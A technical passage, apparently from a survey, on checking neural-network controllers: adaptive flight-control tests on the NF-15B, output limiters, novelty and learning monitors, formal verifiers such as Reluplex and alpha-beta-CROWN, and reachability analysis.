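| Stabilator 2 degrees from trim, formation | A | 3 | 2 |
| Stabilator 2 degrees from trim, formation | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator 2 degrees from trim, 3g turn | B | 2.5 in pitch, 3 in roll | 6 in both |
| Stabilator 4 degrees from trim, 3g turn | A | 4 | 5, or 3 after training manoeuvres |

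Adaptation mostly helped with the canard failure, although that failure was milder than the simulation had predicted. Results with the frozen stabilator were mixed, and Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of sync and sustain each other.

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) traced the abnormal roll response largely to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch axis. The weight reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled but distorted the roll response. In their model, raising the magnitude of a second weight from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 restored a normal response. The learning law never made this change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

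The small differences in the table are not very reliable, because the pilots were learning too. Pilot A, flying without the network both times, rated moving into position 6 on the first flight with a frozen stabilator and 3 on a later flight with the same failure. The roll ratings of 7 are better supported, because Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reproduced the abnormal response using the network weights recorded in flight.

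*Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth) covers later flights with stronger canard failures and uses the stability margin as its main measure. With a canard multiplier of −1.5, an 18 percent drop in pitch-loop gain would have made the aircraft unstable without adaptation, compared with a 44 percent drop with adaptation. But when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the weights kept changing instead of settling, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the rising gain reduced the stability margin at high frequencies.

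### Limits on the network's output

The simplest safeguard is to clip the network's contribution to the command. Its guarantee holds for any learning law and any set of weights. Take the one-number plant from the previous section with feedback gain k = 2. Let n be the network's correction, clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3, and let f be the push from a fault:

dx/dt = −2x − n + f

With no fault, a wholly wrong network can shift the steady state by at most 0.3/2 = 0.15. If its output varies over time, the state still ends up within 0.15 of the target. But clipping also limits a perfect network to cancelling at most 0.3 of a real fault. A push of 1 would move the state to 0.5 without the network. The network can reduce this to 0.35 at best and increase it to 0.65 at worst.

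In loops with more than one state, dividing by the gain can badly underestimate how far the network's output can move the state. A lightly damped loop oscillates after a disturbance, and a network output that switches sign in time with the oscillation makes it grow. In a second-order loop with a damping ratio of 0.1, such an output can move the state up to 6.4 times as far as a constant output of the same size. A limit that allows a steady shift of 0.15 would then allow swings of up to 0.96.

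The guarantee also requires the loop to be stable without the network, and damage can destroy that stability. Suppose the fault is a destabilising force of 3x. The ordinary feedback cancels only 2x of it, which leaves

dx/dt = x − n.

Now the network can bring the state back only from within 0.3 of the target. Beyond that, even its largest allowed correction is too weak.

A fixed limit wide enough for the large, steady corrections a damaged F-15 may need would also let a computer fault command one suddenly. Bomben and colleagues describe a "floating limiter" that separates the two cases by speed. The network's command can change at any rate within a narrow window, which slowly re-centres on the command so that a gradual correction can grow large. A command that changes too fast reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter then holds it to the window's slow rate. The experimental system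 disengages if the command stays at the edge too long or ever crosses a wider fixed boundary. The limiter caused no nuisance trips in normal flying, but aggressive flying disengaged the system a few times. The limiter also delays any correction that must be both large and fast.

The first generation used a cruder safety monitor. According to Williams, it scaled the derivatives to between 0 and 1, combined groups of them into checksums and compared these with stored values. The system switched off after one large error or a smaller error that lasted too long.

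Clipping the command does not limit the stress on the airframe, because the network may combine surface positions that no conventional controller would use. Bomben and colleagues tried to run a model of the structural loads as an onboard monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Instead, they restricted the tests to manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70 percent of the design limit, though a few aileron loads still reached 84 percent. They had to adjust the model's limits after comparing its predictions with loads measured in flight, and in retrospect they judged that it was not accurate enough to serve as a monitor.

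### Drawing a boundary around normal data

A novelty detector flags inputs unlike those seen under normal conditions, to check whether the network is working from sensible data. A limit on the network's output does not show this. The detector has to learn from normal data alone, since nobody can collect examples of every possible failure.

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, built one for the first-generation F-15 system at West Virginia University. They used support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data points x₁, x₂ and so on. With centre a and radius R, the problem is

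minimise R², with |xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² for every i.

The solution makes the centre a weighted average of the data:

a = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1.

Most of the weights αᵢ are zero. The points with positive weights, called support objects, lie on the surface of the sphere and determine it completely. A new point z passes if |z − a|² ≤ R².

A sphere often fits the normal data poorly. Suppose a sensor normally reads either −2 or 2, depending on the flight condition. In one dimension, the smallest "sphere" containing both readings is the interval from −2 to 2, so the detector accepts a reading of 0, which never occurs in normal flight.

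The kernel version fixes this by replacing each product of two data points with a measure of their similarity:

K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²)

K is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. This amounts to drawing the sphere in a different space, where its surface can correspond to a curved or divided boundary around the original data. The acceptance test becomes

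1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + ΣΣ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R².

For the two readings and s = 1, both weights are 0.5 and R² is 0.5. A reading of 0 scores about 1.46, so the detector now rejects it, but it also rejects 2.1, which scores 0.51. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 makes it accept every reading within about 0.83 of either normal reading. With a width of s = 4, the detector would no longer separate the two normal readings and would accept 0 again.

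The width and threshold decide what counts as abnormal, and normal data alone is not enough to determine which settings will catch a failure. Liu and colleagues recommend setting the threshold at the greatest distance the system can tolerate, and say it needs sufficient testing in each application.

The detector was trained on 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator, recorded 20 times a second, which gave 800 data points. Each point had seven numbers: four sensor readings and three derivative errors that served as training data for the learning network. Two more simulated flights, each about 10 seconds long, included a failure at frame 100, five seconds in. In one, the left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees, and in the other, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron.

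In both flights the novelty scores rose after frame 100, so the detector responded to both failures. The missing aileron, the more serious damage, gave higher scores than the stuck stabilator. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and the test provides very little evidence about it because the two flights contained only 200 normal frames between them. Even if the detector had raised no alarms in those frames and the frames were independent, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5 percent per frame, or about one alarm every three seconds.

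The training data were also narrow. The inputs included Mach number and altitude, so a healthy aircraft at a speed or altitude missing from those 40 seconds could look as novel as a damaged one.

### Monitoring the learning itself

Liu and colleagues' second monitor checks whether the learning network is settling. The dynamic cell structure is a map of nodes that spread out during learning to match the shape of the data. For each new data point, one rule moves nearby nodes toward it and another adjusts the links between nodes. The monitor computes four quantities from distances within the map and the corresponding distances in the data. Large values mean the map represents the data poorly.

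A simplified version uses one node and the distance V between it and the incoming data. If the node is at 1 and a failure moves the data to 3, V jumps to 2. If each learning step then moves the node a fifth of the way to the data, V falls to 1.6, then 1.28, and continues toward zero. Liu and colleagues call their four functions Lyapunov-like because a steady fall in their values indicates convergence.

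In the same simulated failures, the monitors' readings were low until they spiked at frame 100. They fell close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, with the stuck stabilator, but took longer with the missing aileron. Engineers can therefore measure directly how long the network takes to adapt, which is when its output is least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues suggest switching the monitor off in flight conditions that a mathematical proof already covers, to save computing time.

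Unlike a proof, the monitor covers only the flight in progress. It also measures how well the network fits its data, not whether the aircraft is stable, and a network can converge perfectly on the readings of a broken sensor.

The second-generation flights, which used a different kind of network, show that judging control quality by weight movement alone can be misleading. During Pilot B's roll oscillation, the roll network's weights hardly moved, so a monitor of those weights would have indicated that learning had settled. In Bosworth's destabilised flights, the weights kept moving even though the low-frequency margin was far better than without the network.

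### Error bars on the network's output

Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes a confidence tool that calculates how uncertain the network's current output is. The tool uses Bayesian statistics, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and narrows their likely values as data arrive. It then calculates a band around the output that should contain the correct value with 95 percent probability.

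The calculation is short for a network with a single weight and output W·x. Suppose W starts with a variance of 1 and each measurement of the correct output has noise of variance s². After measurements at x₁, x₂ and so on, the variance of the output at x is

s² + x²/A, with A = 1 + Σ xᵢ²/s².

With s = 0.1 and ten measurements at x = 0.1, A is 11 and the 95 percent band at x = 1 is ±0.62. The band is wide because measurements at such small inputs give little information about W. Adding ten measurements at x = 1 raises A to 1,011 and narrows the band to ±0.21, most of which is measurement noise.

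With a fixed s, this formula can fail to reveal damage because the width of the band depends on where the measurements were taken, not on whether the network fits them. If damage suddenly changed W, the old data would keep the band narrow around a wrong output. A tool for an adaptive controller therefore has to re-estimate the noise from recent errors or give old data less weight.

Gupta and Schumann show three simulated F-15 flights. In normal flight, the network made a small correction, and the band widened a little during adaptation before narrowing again. When a control surface stuck, the correction was much larger and the band much wider. In the flight with the worst damage, close to the limit of stability, the network's output oscillated strongly and the band was very wide.

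Gupta, Guenther and colleagues ran the tool on a simulated canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band was narrow until the canard failed and the pilot moved the stick, when it widened sharply. It narrowed again as the network adapted, although later commands still caused some learning. They also found that the network reduced the initial disturbance when the canard gain turned negative, but made no difference when the gain was too high. The band measures confidence in the network's output, so a pilot could not tell from it whether the correction would improve handling.

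A handful of runs can show that the band widens when it should, but not that it contains the correct value 95 percent of the time, especially since the calculation assumes normally distributed errors, which a newly damaged aircraft may not produce. Even a perfectly calibrated band misses the correct value in one step out of twenty. The F-15's learning law ran 80 times a second, so a monitor that reacted to every miss would react about four times a second.

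### False alarms and detection delay

A common way to cut false alarms is to wait for several abnormal readings in a row. A detector that checks 20 readings a second and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. If it requires three flagged readings in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms drop to about one every 14 hours, but detection takes about a tenth of a second longer.

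Real errors are rarely independent. A gust that lasts one second disturbs 20 consecutive readings, so requiring three abnormal readings in a row before raising an alarm barely reduces false alarms. To avoid a false alarm from the gust, the detector would have to wait more than a second, which may be too long after a real failure.

Recent monitors for learned robot controllers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a chosen false-alarm rate. Engineers compute novelty scores for a fresh set of normal data and set the threshold at one of the highest. If none of the n normal scores exceeds the threshold, the next normal score will exceed it with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). With 800 further normal points for setting the threshold, Liu and colleagues could have guaranteed no better than one false alarm in 801 readings, or one every 40 seconds.

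Scoring whole flights is more useful than scoring individual readings. If engineers take the highest score from each of 99 normal flights and set the alarm threshold at the largest of these, another normal flight has at most a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, however strongly its readings depend on one another. This guarantee requires the new flight to come from the same mix of conditions as the other 99. That is less likely to hold for a controller that learns, because learning changes how the aircraft flies and therefore what normal data look like. The guarantee also does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

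### Unfamiliar data and the need to learn

Liu and colleagues put their novelty detector in front of the learning network, where it can block abnormal data, such as readings from a faulty sensor. But NASA put a learning network on the aircraft to handle unforeseen damage, which by definition also produces abnormal data. A detector that blocked everything unfamiliar would therefore disable the controller when the aircraft needed it, even if the detector worked exactly as designed.

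In the unstable example above, dx/dt = x − n, a detector that blocks the network for too long can make recovery impossible. Suppose the state is 0.15 from its target when the damage occurs, and the network's correction is limited to 0.3. If the detector blocks the network for half a second, the deviation grows to about 0.25, and the network can still bring the state back. After a full second the deviation reaches 0.41, and no correction within the limit can reverse it.

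The F-15's dead zones had a similar effect, although they blocked small errors instead of unfamiliar data. They were meant to prevent needless learning, but they blocked useful learning during Pilot B's oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the dead zones should be smaller, but not so small that the system became too sensitive.

Filtering data by quality makes more sense than filtering it by familiarity. The first-generation F-15 filtered by quality. Williams describes tests that checked the estimated variance of each derivative, how much information the measurements contained and whether the estimate persisted. The network learned only from estimates that passed. An unfamiliar value could pass if the evidence for it was good, and this allowed the system to find the error in its pretrained network.

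These tests have their own delay. In the 2003 flights, the first valid estimate of one important derivative arrived about four seconds into a manoeuvre designed to make estimation easy. The pilot's own inputs tend to move several control surfaces together, which makes the effects of each surface hard to separate, so the engineers had cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13.

The novelty alarm is still useful for prompting closer checks. If the data are unfamiliar but the learning monitors' readings are falling and the confidence band is narrowing, the network is probably adapting to real damage and should continue within its output limits. If the learning fails to settle, the supervisor can freeze the weights, remove the network's correction or hand over to another controller. Each of these actions can do harm if the alarm is false. With the canard multiplier at −1.5, for example,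 removing the correction would have reduced the loss of gain that the F-15's control loop could tolerate from 44 percent to 18 percent.

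## Bounding the output of a trained network over a range of inputs

Engineers can analyse a trained controller as a fixed mathematical function before it goes into operation. The simplest useful property to prove is that its output stays within given limits whenever each input variable is within a given range.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The standard test for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

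*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks at a time when specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. One property is that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This requires all four turn scores to be higher than the clear-of-conflict score for every input in the box. Another is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. This requires at least one turn score to be lower than the clear-of-conflict score at each input, though it can be a different turn at different inputs. The paper also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes to the input leave the advisory the same.

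The program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. The simplex method can do this search efficiently for linear equations and inequalities, but a ReLU neuron is linear only once its state is fixed as either active, when it passes on its input, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Trying every combination of states is infeasible, because 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

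Reluplex treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables and lets their values violate the ReLU relation while simplex works on the other constraints. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary.

Suppose we want to know whether y − 0.5x can fall to −0.1 or lower, where y = ReLU(x) is a neuron's output and x is between −1 and 1. Simplex might return x = 1 and y = 0, which gives −0.5 but violates y = ReLU(x). Setting y to 1 satisfies that constraint but raises the expression to 0.5, which is too high. We can settle the question by splitting the neuron into two cases. If it is active, x is at least 0 and the expression equals 0.5x. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and the expression equals −0.5x. The expression is never negative in either case, so it cannot reach −0.1.

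Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more, but it was still slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind without its running time growing explosively in the worst case. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. For x between 0 and 1, the expression

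x − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero turns x into a true-or-false variable. For three such variables, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and few computer scientists believe that is possible. The result concerns the worst case, however, and networks trained for control are usually much easier than networks built to encode puzzles.

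### From intervals to straight lines

Most of today's leading tools rely on guaranteed bounds. The bounding method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network one layer at a time.

For x between −1 and 1, each neuron in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never active together. Interval arithmetic misses this because it adds their ranges as if the neurons were independent.

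Linear bound propagation preserves the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. In the example, this line is (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When the program adds the two lines, the x terms cancel, leaving 1.

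The lower line has an adjustable slope α, and the best choice depends on the rest of the expression. For ReLU(x) − 0.5x with x between −1 and 1, a slope of 0 gives the lower bound −0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. A slope of 1 gives 0.5x, which also falls to −0.5, at x = −1. A slope of 0.5 gives 0, the true minimum.

For a network with several layers, the program starts at the output and works backwards. It first writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. This produces a weighted sum of the neurons one layer back, and repeating the step leaves a linear expression in the network's inputs. That expression is easy to minimize over the box by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each input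 with a negative coefficient to its highest.

The lines require limits l and u for every neuron, which the program can obtain by running the same procedure on each neuron in turn. If those limits show that a neuron's input never changes sign, the neuron is stable and needs no approximation, so all the looseness comes from unstable neurons. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient in training, so running it many thousands of times is practical.

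### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes sometimes leave a gap. The function

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

is 0 for negative x, rises with x and stops at 0.5, like a command with a lower and an upper limit. Its minimum between −1 and 1 is 0. Interval arithmetic gives −0.5. The upper line for the second neuron is 0.25(x + 1), so with slope α for the first neuron the linear bound is (α − 0.25)x − 0.25. No choice of α raises its minimum above −0.25.

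Branch and bound handles this by splitting the box, as in the earlier example with four pieces, but it splits again only where a bound is still inconclusive. Here one split at 0 is enough. In the left half, both neurons output zero. In the right half, the first neuron outputs x and the second neuron's upper line becomes 0.5x. Subtracting that line from x leaves 0.5x, which is never negative there. The same split is also enough for ReLU(x) − 0.5x, whatever the slope, because the neuron becomes stable in each half.

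When a network has several inputs, it matters a great deal which one is split. Li and colleagues multiply the size of each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range, and split the input with the largest product. If the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the ranges are 1 and 4 wide, the products are 3 and 0.4, so they split x₁ even though x₂ has the wider range.

Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, where halving the range of each of the five inputs once gives 32 pieces. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, so doing the same gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For large ReLU networks, tools therefore tend to split unstable neurons into an active and an inactive case, as Reluplex did.

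Splitting on a neuron's state does not shrink the input box, so the bound must account for that state another way. In the active case, ReLU(x) − 0.5x equals 0.5x, whose minimum over the whole box from −1 to 1 is −0.5. But x cannot be negative in this case, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, and its minimum over the box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the expression is 0 everywhere, so the bound is exactly 0.

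These two adjustable numbers give α,β-CROWN its name. The verifier, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, first searches for a violation of the property by using gradients to adjust a large batch of inputs. If that fails, it computes bounds once over the whole box and improves the slopes α by gradient ascent. If the result is still inconclusive, it starts branch and bound and keeps looking for violations inside the smaller pieces. For harder cases it adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.

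α,β-CROWN also has bounding lines for tanh, sine, multiplication and many other operations. An engineer can therefore combine the network with the plant's equations in a single expression and bound the whole thing.

### Where exact solvers still help

Reluplex belongs to a family called SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. Mixed-integer programming is the other main exact approach. It gives each unstable neuron, with input z and output y, a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

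y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These inequalities force y to equal z when a = 1 and to equal zero when a = 0. If the solver temporarily lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible y for each z lies on the upper line used in linear bound propagation. Tighter bounds l and u therefore help both methods.

Li and colleagues argue that exact solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, which let α,β-CROWN bound its pieces in parallel. Exact solvers are still worth using for smaller networks, and α,β-CROWN can pass such a network to a mixed-integer solver after tightening l and u. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, continues the SMT approach. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it learns a rule that excludes the combination from the rest of the search. It also uses bounds to detect those contradictions, so it isn't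 purely an exact solver either.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, and the organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for an unanswered task and loses 150 for an incorrect result. Each benchmark is a set of related tasks, on which the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points.

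α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck followed with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. PyRAT comes from CEA List, a French research institute. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The ranking may slightly overstate the winner's performance, since its team proposed at least seven of the 24 benchmarks. But on control-related tasks, it also did best on benchmarks that other groups proposed. The table gives its results on five control-related benchmarks, including the quadrotor benchmark, which its team proposed. The cruise-control benchmark comes from a second track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for.

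| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Tools that settled every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT |
| Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |
| Aircraft taxiing, with a learned image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | nine tools |
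| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | not given | not given | 34 | 16 | α,β-CROWN |

The ACAS Xu tasks combine ten properties with the 45 networks, and each task had a time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds. It took 12.9 seconds on one hard task, which only four other tools solved. Some of the first runs took days, though better hardware accounts for part of the speedup.

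SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much of the progress depends on splitting. It looks for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits. On ACAS Xu it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, though it found counterexamples to 38 of the 47 false ones.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The quadrotor networks are tiny, yet the third-best tool settled only 9 of the 80 tasks, while nine tools settled every task on the taxiing network, which is hundreds of times larger. The number of unstable neurons matters more. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same properties harder to settle.

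Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of its network or describe the properties, so it is hard to judge how useful those 34 proofs would be to a car maker, though the results are more informative about arithmetic.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car or an aircraft rounds the result of every operation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Rounding errors in a typical trained network are far smaller than this, but they can still make a property false if it holds only by a narrow margin in exact arithmetic.

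Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating a property, which changed the property being checked. Suppose the output must stay below 0.5 and its true maximum is 0.49995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the rules would accept both one tool's proof of the property and another tool's report of 0.49995 as a violation.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the specified range. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overturns any other tool's proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the other tool's proof still counts.

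On the cruise-control network, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 properties and found 16 violated, whereas Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have verified at least one property that another tool found violated, yet no tool received a penalty. The most likely explanation is that the counterexample was valid only within the tolerance. An engineer should treat such a property as unproved.

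The new rules make the scoring repeatable, but they do not establish how the network will behave on a different processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run is itself a rounded calculation. Engineers can guard against this by proving a stricter limit than the machine needs, for example 0.49 instead of 0.5, and checking that rounding on the actual hardware cannot change the output by more than the difference. If engineers compress the weights to fewer digits before installing the network, they need to verify the compressed version.

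Verifiers also round their calculations, and a rounding error in a bound can make a verifier appear to prove a property that the network narrowly violates. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding on CPUs. They do not make that claim for GPUs, which provide much of the speed of current tools.

### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and sometimes give wrong answers. In the main track, the organisers recorded 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Most of these counts are a poor measure of false proofs because they include badly reported counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. PyRAT had no incorrect results, and neither did Vibecheck, although an AI tool had largely written it.

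A lack of penalties is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs and searches near those that give the most extreme outputs, and its developer acknowledges that its claims of safety are unsound. It still earned points for 115 ACAS Xu properties that it reported as proved, and it received no penalties for ACAS Xu.

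In a less obvious case, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have found a better method, but it had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition results therefore cannot show whether ACT's extra 77 proofs are valid.

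Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, in much the same way as described earlier. The other hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them, and it produced α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result. Neither can show that a tool is free of bugs. A better long-term solution is for each verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a goal for future competitions. For now, an engineer with a safety-critical network should at least run two verifiers that share as little code as possible.

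### One output and the closed loop

Even a correct proof of this kind covers only a single decision. A verifier would prove that the example controller −0.5x keeps its command between −5 and 5 for every x between −10 and 10. It would prove the same limits for the sign-flipped controller +0.5x, which drives the state away from its target.

The ACAS Xu properties have the same limitation. A network that never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close may still output a turn in the wrong direction, or one that comes too late. To rule out a collision, engineers have to feed the possible advisories into a model of how both aircraft move, bound the resulting positions, and use those positions as the network's next inputs. The errors in the bounds accumulate from one step to the next.

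## Computing where the controlled system can go in a fixed time

Reachability analysis follows the closed loop forward from a set of starting states at once. Each step uses bounds on the network's output, as in the previous section, and the main difficulty is keeping these bounds from getting looser with each step.

### One step at a time

The program starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands that the network can give from any state in that set. It applies the plant's equations to those states and commands, checks whether the resulting set overlaps the unsafe region, and repeats the process from the new set.

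Suppose the example controller has an error of up to 0.1, the state starts between 6 and 8, and any state below −1 is unsafe because the machine has overshot its target. The first command then lies between −4.1 and −2.9. The crudest method adds the range of commands to the range of states, which puts the next state between 1.9 and 5.1. Repeating this twice gives −0.75 to 4.25 and then about −3 to 4.7. The last range extends below −1, so the check fails. This is a false alarm, because the state after three steps actually lies between about 0.6 and 1.2.

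Most plants move continuously, but a digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between (sample-and-hold). A robot could hit the corner of an obstacle between two readings and be clear of it at both. The program therefore also computes and checks a tube, a set containing every state that the plant can visit between readings.

### Why the sets grow

The false alarm came from pairing the highest state with the command for the lowest one, a combination that can't occur. The error from ignoring the command's dependence on the state compounds quickly. With the perfect controller u = −0.5x and a starting state between −1 and 1, each step multiplies the computed width by 1.5, while the true width halves. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, which is 3¹⁰ (59,049) times as wide as the true range of about −0.001 to 0.001.

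Sets of two or more variables can also grow because the program stores them in a simple shape, a problem called the wrapping effect. Suppose the true set is a square that the plant turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the program stores the smallest upright box around it. After the first step, the box is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step turns this box, and the program stores a still larger one around it. After eight steps, the true square has made a full turn, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

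Any oscillating system can make the box grow this way. TORA, a standard benchmark, is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. On a plot of the cart's position against its velocity, the state rotates about 57 degrees a second. Redrawing an upright box once a second over the benchmark's 20 seconds would enlarge it by a factor of about 640, even ignoring the weight's small influence. A starting range 0.1 wide would grow to 64, while the specification allows a range only 4 wide. Shorter steps make the growth worse, since redrawing the box ten times a second would enlarge it by a factor of more than 70 million.

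### Keeping the sets tight

To preserve the dependence between state and command, the program can use the straight-line bounds from the previous section:

−0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1

Adding x puts the next state within 0.1 of 0.5x, so a start between 6 and 8 leads to the correct range of 2.9 to 4.1. Li and colleagues do this for plants that move in discrete steps. Wrapping can still occur between steps if the program stores the result as a box and starts the next step from that box.

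A zonotope avoids this. It is the set of points reached by adding a list of vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. An x that ranges from −1 to 1 is written as x = a, where a is one of these numbers. The perfect command is −0.5a, and adding it to x gives exactly 0.5a because both terms use the same a. Zonotopes also rotate without growing, since rotating each vector rotates the whole shape.

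ReLU neurons still add some looseness. For an input z between −1 and 1,

ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25b,

where b is a new number between −1 and 1 that covers the gap between the straight line and the bent one. The two-neuron version of the controller needs two such numbers, b and c, and the next state becomes 0.5a − 0.125b + 0.125c, which lies between −0.75 and 0.75. After ten steps the range is about ±0.056. That is far wider than the true ±0.001, but it is shrinking. The list of vectors grows at every step, so programs merge some of them from time to time, which brings back a little wrapping.

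An ordinary zonotope describes a set as a center plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of these numbers and so can represent curves such as (a, a²) exactly, which ordinary zonotopes cannot. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which place linear constraints on the numbers. NNV can therefore represent a ReLU exactly by splitting the set into an active and an inactive part, but the number of parts can double with each unstable neuron.

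Nonlinear plants need something more. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small range that covers the error. TORA's equations contain a sine, for example, and for angles between −1 and 1

sin(x) = x − x³/6 + r, with |r| at most 0.0084.

In a Taylor model, the polynomial tracks how the current state depends on the starting state, and only the remainder r loses that connection. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it converts between the two whenever the controller acts. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, combines the network's linear bounds symbolically with the plant's Taylor models. Verisig treats the network as if it were another plant, which it can do because tanh and similar functions satisfy simple differential equations. POLAR approximates each neuron by a polynomial and carries Taylor models through the network layer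 by layer.

immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, does much less work per step. It writes down equations for how the limits of the set move and solves them like an ordinary simulation, so a single run bounds every trajectory. It also has a tighter version that uses flat-sided shapes other than upright boxes.

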